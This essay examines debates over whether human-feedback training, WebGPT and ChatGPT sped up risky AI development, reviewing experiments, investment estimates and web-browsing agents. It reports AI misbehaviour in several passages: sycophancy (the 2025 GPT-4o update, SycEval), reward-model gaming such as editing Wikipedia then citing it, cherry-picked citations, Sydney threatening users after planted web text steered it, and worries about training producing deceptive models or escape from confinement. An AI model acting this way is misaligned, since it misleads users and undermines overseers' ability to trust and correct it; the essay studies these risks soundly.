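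Habryka believed WebGPT and much of the work on human feedback pushed the field towards systems that are harder to align, though he allowed that human feedback might bring safety benefits of similar size. Christiano thought critics were making the wrong comparison. He said that without reinforcement learning, developers would need much more intelligent text predictors to get the same usefulness, and he considered those more likely to deceive people. Neither claim had much evidence in 2022. In a similar dispute, over whether human feedback is less safe than imitation, Christiano said the differences were probably small and that experiments were needed.

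Nielsen later made a broader objection, arguing in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the main danger would remain even if alignment succeeded, because very capable AI would give destructive power to whoever used it. A doomsday cult, for example, might ask for help designing a virus. Developers can train a model to refuse, but other people can undo that training. Nielsen cited a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly released model far more helpful in producing pandemic agents.

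In 2026 Nielsen compared alignment to trying to make matches safe, whereas societies control fire through building materials, alarms and fire codes. He wants more people outside the AI companies to work on such defences. He still finds Christiano's defence of human feedback "thoughtful but unconvincing". His argument applies to nearly everything that makes AI attractive to customers, so it gives little reason to single out WebGPT or Elicit. It also depends on how easily people could make and use such weapons, and he accepts that well-informed people have very different intuitions about that.

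These objections can conflict. Critics who fear a false sense of safety think that human feedback does too little to align models. Nielsen's worry grows as alignment techniques improve, because better-behaved systems sell faster. A critic could consistently hold that human feedback works well enough to sell chatbots and too poorly to control dangerous systems, but would need evidence for each claim.

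### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Part of the dispute comes from different views of how AI might go wrong, which the history of these projects can't settle. A commenter on *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem* suggested that human feedback may be worthwhile if AI's capabilities and its ability to deceive both grow gradually. People who expect a sudden jump in either will see much less value in it. The commenter thought the two sides might stop disagreeing about human feedback if they agreed about the risk.

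Another difference is temperament. Christiano said he tends to explain the spread of technologies by fundamentals, such as better models and falling costs, whereas Habryka gives more weight to chance and particular decisions. But the two sides also disagree about four factual questions, and one project bears on each.

1. **Was human feedback a bottleneck for ChatGPT?** The critics are right if developers had no good substitute and nobody else was close to supplying one. The builders are right if a model trained to imitate good conversations would have been nearly as popular.

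2. **Did WebGPT lead other developers to connect their models to the web?** Later teams that built on its design would support the critics. Earlier or independent work on the same idea would support the builders, who thought that this kind of progress would happen without them.

3. **When a safer method also performs better, do developers adopt the part that makes it safer?** OpenAI hoped so when it published its work on process supervision. If companies kept the long chains of reasoning but went back to rewarding only final answers, the commercial benefit spread without much of the safety benefit.

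4. **Can a product built for careful reasoning stay careful once it has to compete?** Elicit would support the builders if it kept its checkable steps and led larger rivals to copy them. It would support the critics if competition pushed it towards whatever sold best, or if the main result was a bigger market for AI research tools.

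## Human feedback and the success of ChatGPT

By January 2023, two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Analysts at the bank UBS said they could not recall a consumer internet product growing faster in twenty years. OpenAI had trained it with human feedback, so critics hold the researchers who developed that method partly responsible for the boom. But ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window, and used a better underlying model than GPT-3, and it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to its success.

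### From video games to a product

Christiano describes mostly delays in the years after 2017. He considered starting with synthetic feedback, in which a program plays the part of the human judge, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would make a more convincing demonstration. After the robots and Atari games, he planned to have human feedback working on language models in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year, he wanted a prototype of amplification, in which people judge hard tasks with help from AI systems. Both timelines were about two and a half times too optimistic. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had helped him try human feedback on an older type of language model, but the results didn't look good enough to pursue.

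Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then. He wanted to get human feedback working and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined human feedback until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led and that produced InstructGPT. So the safety researchers brought the method into the product themselves, rather than a commercial team copying it from their papers.

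The polished version was a system for summarising Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave long-term safety as part of their motivation. A made-up detail in a summary does little harm and is easy to catch, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

They collected about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted a reward model to them, and trained language models to maximise

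R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The fraction compares how likely the model now is to write that summary with how likely it was before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate. If a summary has become 100 times as likely, its reward falls by about 4.6β. This penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text that people have judged, because the reward model's scores may be unreliable on other text.

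People preferred the summaries of a model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters.

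They also explained that they couldn't afford one important comparison. Their imitation models had learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write. A fairer test would have trained those models on good summaries, written with as many paid hours as the human feedback had taken, which was thousands. So the experiment showed that human feedback beats copying mediocre examples. Christiano and Habryka later argued about whether it also beats copying good ones.

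InstructGPT followed in March 2022. Ouyang and colleagues presented it as alignment research on existing systems, which could quickly show what worked. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples of following instructions, so a good prompt could produce part of the improvement.

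The extra training that turned GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks their customers had. This safety result was also a strong commercial argument for human feedback.

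In discussing the wider impact of their work, neither team mentioned the possibility that it could bring powerful AI closer. Stiennon and colleagues warned that malicious users could train models to manipulate people's beliefs or make people dependent on them, and that automation could cost many jobs. Ouyang and colleagues warned that models which follow instructions better are easier to misuse, for example to write misinformation, and discussed who should have access to such models.

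### Human feedback compared with imitation

Habryka first replied to Christiano that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations.

The InstructGPT experiments give Habryka some support. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers about 73% of the time over those of a model of the same size that had only imitated human-written answers. But InstructGPT had learned from those same written answers and from rankings on some 33,000 prompts, so it benefited from more human work as well as a different method.

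Comparing two models that OpenAI sold to developers comes closer to a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation only. It trained text-davinci-003, an improved version, with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and released it on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

The second model, text-davinci-003, was hardly better on conventional tests. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen et al., 2023) compared the two models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language-understanding task. They performed about equally on most, and text-davinci-003 did worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made the model's responses more human-like but had not directly made it better at the tasks.

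Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* is more favourable. Scale, a data company, had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003, so it had an interest in the result, although it published the unflattering findings too. It asked text-davinci-003 and its predecessor to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the newer model was slightly less accurate (87.2% against 91.6%). Without examples, its accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's. It could also write rhyming verse, which the older model mostly couldn't. But it was wordier, averaging 42 words against 23 when Scale asked for one-sentence summaries.

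These results are consistent because reinforcement learning added little knowledge but made the model do what people asked without needing examples. Developers gained only a little from this because they already knew to put examples in their prompts, but members of the public, who just type a question, gained much more. Benchmarks that supply examples therefore understate the method's value in a consumer product.

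The comparison also isolates the effect of human feedback less well than both sides implied. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, so it had already learned from people's judgments, though without a reward model. Comparing it with text-davinci-003 measures what the reward model and reinforcement learning added but leaves out what the ratings had already contributed, which understates the effect of human feedback. The comparison could also overstate that effect, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the data.

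Better base models mattered as well. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 in the same way, but built the first on GPT-3 and the second on a newer model that had also been trained on a lot of computer code. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-001 was the weakest model on most tasks, apart from the original GPT-3. Habryka had guessed that there were no major updates between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but Christiano was right that there were. Habryka's mistake was easy to make because OpenAI did not at first tell the public that text-davinci-002 belonged to a new generation.

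### The chat window, and Bing's bad behaviour

Christiano thought the presentation mattered more than the training method. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary people and made it very easy to try. Most of them hadn't noticed how good GPT-3 already was, let alone its successors, so they discovered more than two years of progress at once. One commenter agreed, and thought a journalist or an investor would have been just as impressed by a chatbot that relied on imitation and clever prompts, if it was free and easy to use.

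Another commenter had talked with text-davinci-002 and run a few small Turing tests on it, with unimpressive results. This commenter thought ChatGPT was qualitatively better on the day it came out. A third attributed much of the difference to ChatGPT's longer memory within a conversation, which probably didn't come from human feedback. These are only impressions, but they make it hard to believe that the chat window alone explains ChatGPT's success.

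It may be more useful to compare the methods' worst answers than their average quality. One commenter guessed that imitation and reinforcement learning produce similarly good answers, but that reinforcement learning is better at preventing bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, as Microsoft had learned from Tay. Habryka said the biggest problem with earlier attempts had been controlling what the chatbot says, including keeping it away from controversial statements. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that those attempts used far weaker models.

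An apparent test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in its Bing search engine. Sydney insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Habryka argued that, if so, the next-best method had failed to produce a viable product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use human feedback to fix it.

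This argument depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained the system, and there were other differences. Sydney read live search results, and some users planted text on the web to steer it. One critic of the argument noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though neither used reinforcement learning from human feedback. That suggests Microsoft had done the imitation training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical, and said he would happily bet that more imitation training would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's. "Not viable" was also too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service running.

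Human feedback probably helped make ChatGPT possible in the form it took. It made the model usable by people who didn't know how to write prompts, and it may well have made the model behave well enough for a company to release under its own name. But the evidence doesn't show that a carefully trained imitation model would have failed with the public, and nobody released one alongside ChatGPT for comparison.

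### Whether other laboratories were close behind

If imitation was a poor substitute for human feedback, the size of the effect depends on how soon someone else would have developed human feedback. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own system for it, even though GPT-3 had been out for a long time. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

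Other groups had also had the idea. Stiennon and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had already trained a summariser in 2019 on a reward function learned from 2,500 human-rated summaries, and that researchers had tried similar methods on dialogue, translation and story-writing. Making it work on a large, general-purpose language model was harder. DeepMind did that in 2022 with a chatbot called Sparrow, but Irving was a senior author of the Sparrow paper, so it was not an independent discovery either.

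Christiano's best example was John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and was first author of the paper that introduced PPO, the algorithm both the summarisation and InstructGPT teams used. He had turned to language models after seeing GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done this or something equally good. Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman had safety motives himself. He thought Schulman would have avoided the work if people had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

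Schulman's motives probably matter less than the fact that the algorithm already existed and people already understood it. Once GPT-3 existed, the remaining steps were to collect rankings and get a known algorithm to run on a large model, so a delay of many years seems unlikely. But Habryka is right that the best-known large-scale examples trace back to the same small group of people, which makes it hard to show that the delay would have been only a few months.

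### Dollars and weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was worth $10 billion of extra investment. This seemed totally unreasonable to Christiano until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with all AI investment in 2023, which Habryka put at $200 to 500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. The $10 billion is 2 to 5% of that total, and Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree.

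Another commenter thought the total was far too high. If four big technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, each would be paying for roughly 55,000 people to work on it, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies spent $50 billion combined. Habryka's $10 billion would be a much larger share of that total, though that figure might then also be too high.

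If progress is proportional to spending, spending an extra 2% for one year produces about one extra week of progress, and an extra 5% produces about two and a half. Christiano's estimate was lower, at less than a week for a one-year increase and one to two weeks if the higher spending continued. He expected diminishing returns and thought skilled people might matter as well as money. He guessed that the total effect of releasing ChatGPT was one to four weeks.

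Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and from expecting extra investment now to lead to more later. He also worried about the race because he expected regulation to be much harder to pass with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford.

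These estimates are all for ChatGPT, and human feedback deserves only part of the credit. Habryka gave it at least half, which would make its share 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have done nearly as well, which would make the share due to human feedback almost nothing. They therefore disagreed much more about human feedback than about ChatGPT itself.

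Christiano also thought it made more sense to ask how much money had arrived early, and how early. He expected the public to realise what these models could do by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. On that view, much of the $10 billion would have arrived anyway, a few months later. This is a decent defence of releasing ChatGPT, but a weaker defence of human feedback, because OpenAI also used it to train GPT-4.

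Early in the exchange, Christiano had objected that Habryka's method would explain far too much. AI investment also depended on OpenAI existing, on Microsoft's willingness to fund it, on decisions at Google and on much else. If each got credit on the same scale, he said, the total would come to far more than 100% of the variance in investment. (Variance measures how widely a quantity could have varied, and is the square of the standard deviation.)

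He later corrected this in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total, but the sizes of their effects don't. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes could each move it up or down by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The effects add up to $1,000 billion if direction is ignored, but most of them cancel because some raise investment and others lower it. A $10 billion effect therefore accounts for only 1% of the variance, so there can be many others of the same size.

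Adding up counterfactual effects also fails when causes depend on each other. If ChatGPT needed both a strong base model and human feedback, removing either would have lost the whole $10 billion. Each then has a counterfactual effect of $10 billion, and the two add up to $20 billion, twice what was at stake. So it can be true both that ChatGPT would have failed without human feedback and that it would have failed without a better base model.

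In a later footnote, Christiano estimated an acceleration of a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps a few days, from his own work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020. He added that this was in some sense a big acceleration and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as unimportant. The estimate covers only his own part, so it doesn't contradict his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT.

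### What the head start bought for oversight

The builders weighed those days or weeks against the harder methods that human feedback was supposed to make possible, and some of those methods did follow. Ouyang and colleagues pointed to earlier OpenAI work on summarising whole books, which is a real oversight problem because a judge can't easily tell whether a summary is right without reading the book. That team used human feedback throughout to train a model to summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that people could check one manageable piece at a time.

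Later projects built on the methods of the 2017 plan. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful according to a list of written principles, and trained on those judgments in place of people's. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model that finds bugs in other models' code.

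The promised sequence did happen, but several years late. Christiano had wanted an amplification prototype by the end of 2018, and he later admitted that most of the follow-up work had needed much stronger models than he expected. Because of the head start, safety researchers had working tools when those models arrived. That had some value, but somebody else would probably have provided usable tools soon afterwards. Which of the later methods spread also matters. Replacing human judges with a model doesn't by itself help people check work they can't judge, but it saves money, so companies have a good reason to do it whether or not it improves oversight.

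### Truthfulness and flattery

Human feedback made models somewhat more truthful. On customers' tasks that called for using only the information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The improvement is less clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues said in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they called the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

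The InstructGPT researchers made no claim about the model's honesty, because they had no way to tell what a model believes. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT learned to do what the user asked, even when the request was harmful. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

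The contractors' preferences also seemed to make InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. Asked what happens when you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, given all the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it answered this way because they had told contractors to reward humility.

Stiennon and colleagues had already found that training a model lightly against an early reward model improved its summaries. When they optimized harder against it, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. Because a reward model learns what judges like, it can also learn to reward qualities they like for bad reasons.

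The most familiar example is sycophancy, the researchers' term for a model telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised almost anything they said, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

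The problem extends beyond that update. Fanous and colleagues, in *SycEval* (2025), asked models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes were to a correct answer, but in about 15% of cases the models changed to a wrong one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when those actions involved deceiving someone.

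Neither result shows how much of this comes from human feedback, because neither compares the same model with and without it. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models can be sycophantic before any such training, presumably because people on the web often agree with each other and a larger model is better at guessing what its user thinks. Human feedback adds a reason for the tendency to persist. Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a flattering model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet people trusted the flattering model more and preferred it. A company that trains a model on its users' approval will therefore tend to make it more flattering, unless the company measures flattery separately and penalises it.

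## Web browsing, citations and agents on the open internet

WebGPT's builders valued it mainly for its citations. Critics feared that other developers would also let models act freely on the live web, as WebGPT had, choosing its own searches and links over dozens of steps.

### How WebGPT answered a question

Nakano and colleagues give the example of a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. At each turn, the model receives a summary containing the question, the visible part of the web page, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions and the number of actions it has left. It replies with a command, such as a search for how to train crows, and can issue up to 100 commands. The model starts afresh each turn, so the summary is its only record of earlier steps.

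When WebGPT finds a useful passage, it issues a command to quote it. The program checks that the words are on the page and stores them with the page's title and domain name. So the model can misread a source or choose a bad one, but it can't add an invented quotation to its references. Browsing ends when the model issues a command to stop, or when it runs out of actions or room for quotations. The model can also mark a question as nonsense or controversial and skip the answer. Otherwise it receives the question again with its quotations and writes an answer from them.

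GPT-3 couldn't use this browser at first because it hadn't been trained on the commands, so the team trained it to imitate the roughly 6,000 demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the 21,500 comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for simple explanations of almost anything. The best version used the largest GPT-3 model to generate 64 answers to each question and the reward model to select the highest-scoring one.

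John Schulman, one of the project's leaders, described the raters' work on the podcast TalkRL shortly before ChatGPT came out. A rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers, and the training used only the final verdict. The raters also scored each answer for such qualities as coherence and factual accuracy, but using those scores gave the team little extra benefit, which Schulman found frustrating. The questions ranged over science, history and current events, and the raters didn't necessarily know anything about the topic. Schulman thought they would have found it very hard to judge the answers without citations.

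### What WebGPT achieved

People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates the demonstrators wouldn't normally get above 50%. Such a model still might, though, by making fewer careless mistakes than they do.

Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues explain why this comparison is less informative. They removed WebGPT's citations to make it fairer, but the answers still differed in style from Reddit's. People also go to that forum for fresh, simplified explanations, which the raters were not looking for, and many questions there get only a few low-effort replies.

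On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the best WebGPT model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. GPT-3 is a poor standard of comparison because it could avoid falsehoods by not answering. When given a prompt that encouraged it to be helpful, it replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT still did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but worse than people. In one failure, it quoted an unreliable source and asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

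These results are good evidence that WebGPT repeated fewer popular misconceptions. The evidence that it made up fewer things is weaker. Nakano and colleagues believed it did, because earlier research had found that models with access to documents invent less, and because WebGPT was about as accurate as the demonstrators on ELI5. But they didn't test this directly, since their labelers found subtle inventions hard to spot, even though the project's purpose was to make answers easy to check.

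### Whether it was "reinforcement learning on the internet"

In August 2022 Habryka described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", which he considered about the worst direction for AI in terms of immediate risks. The team did train some versions by reinforcement learning, letting them browse the live web and rewarding them according to the reward model's score for the finished answer. People preferred the largest such version's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

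Best-of-64 did better, at 68%, and adding reinforcement learning to it helped little, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its best model. Nakano and colleagues suggested that best-of-64 did better partly because, with 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and then judge with hindsight which visits were worthwhile. Reinforcement learning also seemed more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

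So Habryka's phrase is wrong about the model that produced the main results. This is only a limited defence, because best-of-64 also selects the answers that the reward model scores highest. However, it only chooses among finished answers. If one attempt succeeds by a trick, the model is no more likely to try it next time, whereas reinforcement learning would make the trick more likely. Hilton described one such trick, in which a model edits Wikipedia and then cites it. Nakano and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would probably encourage this if a model able to fill in web forms ever stumbled on it, even if no demonstrator had done it.

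Christiano said that even with reinforcement learning, WebGPT's reward came from people's judgments of its answers or browsing, not from long-term effects on the internet that nobody could inspect. This didn't reassure Habryka, who thought that rewarding a model for human approval, while giving it far more possible actions than anybody could supervise, was just the sort of training that would make it strategic and deceptive. WebGPT was too weak to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so it couldn't settle the disagreement.

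WebGPT's access to the web was also limited, since it couldn't fill in forms. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following links can have side effects. One commenter on the announcement explained that a link is only supposed to fetch a page, but on many badly built websites it can log a user out or delete a file.

### What its builders warned about

Nakano and colleagues worried that people would trust WebGPT too much. It made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made all its statements, including the false ones, look more authoritative. They connected this with automation bias, the well-documented tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. The danger was greatest for questions unlike those in training, on which WebGPT could make more mistakes than people do.

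OpenAI saw that WebGPT's training method rewarded references that labelers found convincing, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly. WebGPT also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. Asked why a food was unhealthy, for example, such a system might search only for harms. Every citation could then be accurate while the answer as a whole was misleading. OpenAI wrote that there were already signs of cherry-picking, and that citations would eventually not be enough because a sufficiently capable model would choose its sources to persuade. It hoped that debate would help with this problem.

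There was also no agreed way to decide which sources deserve trust. The team had to make difficult judgments for its labelers and did not expect everyone to agree with those judgments. The model didn't seem to pick up much of the nuance anyway.

They wanted the burden of proof for web access, which they thought should rise with capability, to apply even during training, before any customer has used the model. They suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access early. (A tripwire usually means a planted opportunity to misbehave that alerts the developers when a model takes it.)

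### The argument over web access

Habryka didn't think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was risky, but he guessed that most of WebGPT's effect would be to lead more people to pursue the same direction. He mentioned Adept, a start-up that seemed to be taking a similar approach. He supported looking for dangerous behaviour early, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement that this kind of research should soon stop. He didn't think the WebGPT team had made that clear.

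Hilton had considered this objection earlier in 2022, in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, under the heading "AI unboxing". (Boxing an AI means cutting it off from the outside world.) He argued that more capable systems need less access to do harm, so only severe restrictions would make anyone much safer, and those would greatly hinder research. He saw web access as an advantage in the short term, because researchers could discover risks and learn how to evaluate them while the stakes were low.

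He took more seriously the worry that there might be a period when AI is capable enough to cause serious damage but not to escape from a sealed environment, which would make a habit of giving models web access dangerous. He didn't find this persuasive, but he still proposed that developers think carefully before training models on tasks that require side effects in the real world.

Habryka couldn't follow Hilton's main argument. If a capable model can do great harm with very little access, he replied, that is a reason to restrict access a lot, and a company that wants to lead on safety should accept the sacrifice. He also thought partial restrictions would help, because a model with less exposure to the world has fewer chances to learn how the world works and how to manipulate people. Habryka's argument is stronger. Hilton's premise rules out partial restrictions, but it leaves open whether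 to restrict models severely or hardly at all, and he supported his choice only by saying the sacrifice was hard to justify.

Christiano gave a fuller defence. A developer who wants a certain amount of useful work from AI can get it from a very intelligent model with no web access, or from a less intelligent one that can look things up and act. He preferred the second because he thought more intelligent models are more dangerous, which was much the same reason he gave for defending reinforcement learning. In his view, denying a model web access therefore adds "a tiny bit of safety" but has a considerable drawback. He also feared that if developers relied on confinement to control a dangerous system, a single leak could be catastrophic.

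This works if developers treat access and intelligence as substitutes. But a company under commercial pressure can increase both, and the leading companies have done so since 2022. Another commenter objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Developers might prefer a model that is very good at its task but ignorant of anything that would help it seize control, and restricting what it can read is one way to get that.

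Christiano also thought that if a successor to WebGPT visibly gamed its reward, the example would do a lot to reduce risk, with almost no downside. He conceded that the best argument against the project was that it was "a cool thing to do with AI" and might draw more people and money into the area. He could imagine this making publication harmful on balance, though he didn't think it was.

His opinion mattered because the WebGPT team had discussed these risks with him during the project, and he had told them that the case for serious risk was very weak. He believed that better arguments at the time would probably have stopped the project. If he was right, this was an unusual case in which critics could have changed the outcome.

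### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

WebGPT's best-documented influence is on ChatGPT's conversational format, which has little to do with the web. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said it was clear to him after the first version of WebGPT that the next one should be conversational, because people always want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes needs to ask what they mean. The team built the conversational version on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the start of 2022, and soon found that it was good at helping with code.

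This agrees with the *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, which says that Hilton handed Schulman the chat version of WebGPT, which became ChatGPT. Schulman adds that browsing was one of the assistant's features, but the team came to emphasize it less because the model already knew so much that browsing wasn't the most interesting part. The team later mixed its conversation data with the data used for the instruction-following models.

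The public therefore got ChatGPT, WebGPT's descendant, without the references that had justified WebGPT as safety work. Many users didn't realise that ChatGPT couldn't open web pages. Willison, in *Misconceptions about large language models*, described seeing many people paste in a web address and ask for a summary. ChatGPT gained web access through plug-ins on 23 March 2023, according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an overview on a personal website. By then Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been searching the web for more than a month.

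It is harder to estimate how much difference WebGPT made to ChatGPT than this history suggests. Schulman told Patel that plenty of people were already thinking about chat, and mentioned Google's LaMDA and the earlier Meena. He considered them good at conversation but better suited to entertainment than to jobs like rewriting someone's code. WebGPT gave OpenAI a team that was already working on useful answers to real questions. That may well have saved some months, but OpenAI would probably have built a useful chatbot before long anyway, given how much better its underlying models had become.

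### Others who connected models to search

Other laboratories were doing similar work, which is the main evidence against blaming WebGPT for web-connected AI. About six months before WebGPT, researchers at Facebook published a chatbot that wrote its own search queries and used the results in its replies. A commenter pointed this out in the 2022 discussion and thought it counted against the claim that WebGPT had sped things up, since OpenAI was following the field. Habryka said he hadn't known about the Facebook work.

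VentureBeat surveyed this research in early 2022, describing Facebook's BlenderBot 2.0, which searched for current information about things like films, and LaMDA, which checked its own statements against the web. DeepMind had just published a system that took the first 20 results from Google, selected 50 promising paragraphs, generated four answers from each and chose the best of the 200. DeepMind's researchers claimed that it improved accuracy by up to 30% on questions that a single paragraph could answer. They also said the method would work with almost any language model with little modification, so companies could use it without WebGPT.

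Habryka replied that Facebook's system had much more limited access. It wrote a query and received some documents, whereas WebGPT could start new searches and follow links depending on what it had just read. The difference is real, so the dispute covers two separate effects, one from searching and then answering from the results, and one from interactive browsing. The first would clearly have happened without WebGPT, because several groups had systems that did this within a few months of each other.

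Fewer systems had controlled a browser over many steps, but OpenAI didn't invent that either. Nakano and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that trained systems to operate web browsers, and a 2021 system that learned to make a series of searches. Schulman told TalkRL that OpenAI had tried to control browsers in a very early project called World of Bits, where the system had to work from the pixels on the screen. OpenAI gave up for a few years because the attempt was far too early. It returned to the idea with WebGPT once language models were good enough to work from a page's text.

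Schulman also said that one purpose of WebGPT was to find out whether a language model could become a kind of agent. This wasn't obvious in advance, because the web contains a great deal of finished writing but little record of how people carry out a task step by step. He thought WebGPT had shown that a model could. For him, at least, progress towards agents was part of the aim and not strictly a spillover. Other developers could also learn from WebGPT that a few thousand demonstrations were enough.

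### The agents that followed

Habryka was right about the direction. In early 2025, OpenAI released two products that do much more than WebGPT. Operator uses a browser on the user's behalf and can fill in forms and order groceries. Deep research spends many minutes reading websites, then writes a report with citations. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it had trained deep research by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, so Habryka's phrase fits deep research better than it fits the best version of WebGPT.

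It's unclear whether WebGPT led to OpenAI's later products Operator and deep research. Operator works from images of the screen, as World of Bits did, while WebGPT read text. Deep research resembles WebGPT more closely, but OpenAI attributed it to the methods behind its reasoning models. Outside OpenAI, *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* describes the search company Perplexity as based on WebGPT, but this is second-hand and could mean anything from a copied design to general inspiration. By 2025, any company with a capable model had an obvious reason to let it use websites. WebGPT probably made some of this work happen sooner, but nobody has shown how much sooner.

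Hilton's line about side effects has not held up well, because companies now sell agents for tasks that require them, such as ordering groceries. A developer could still respect the line in training by using copies of websites. This precaution became more important in 2026, when several agents under test or in training reached real systems.

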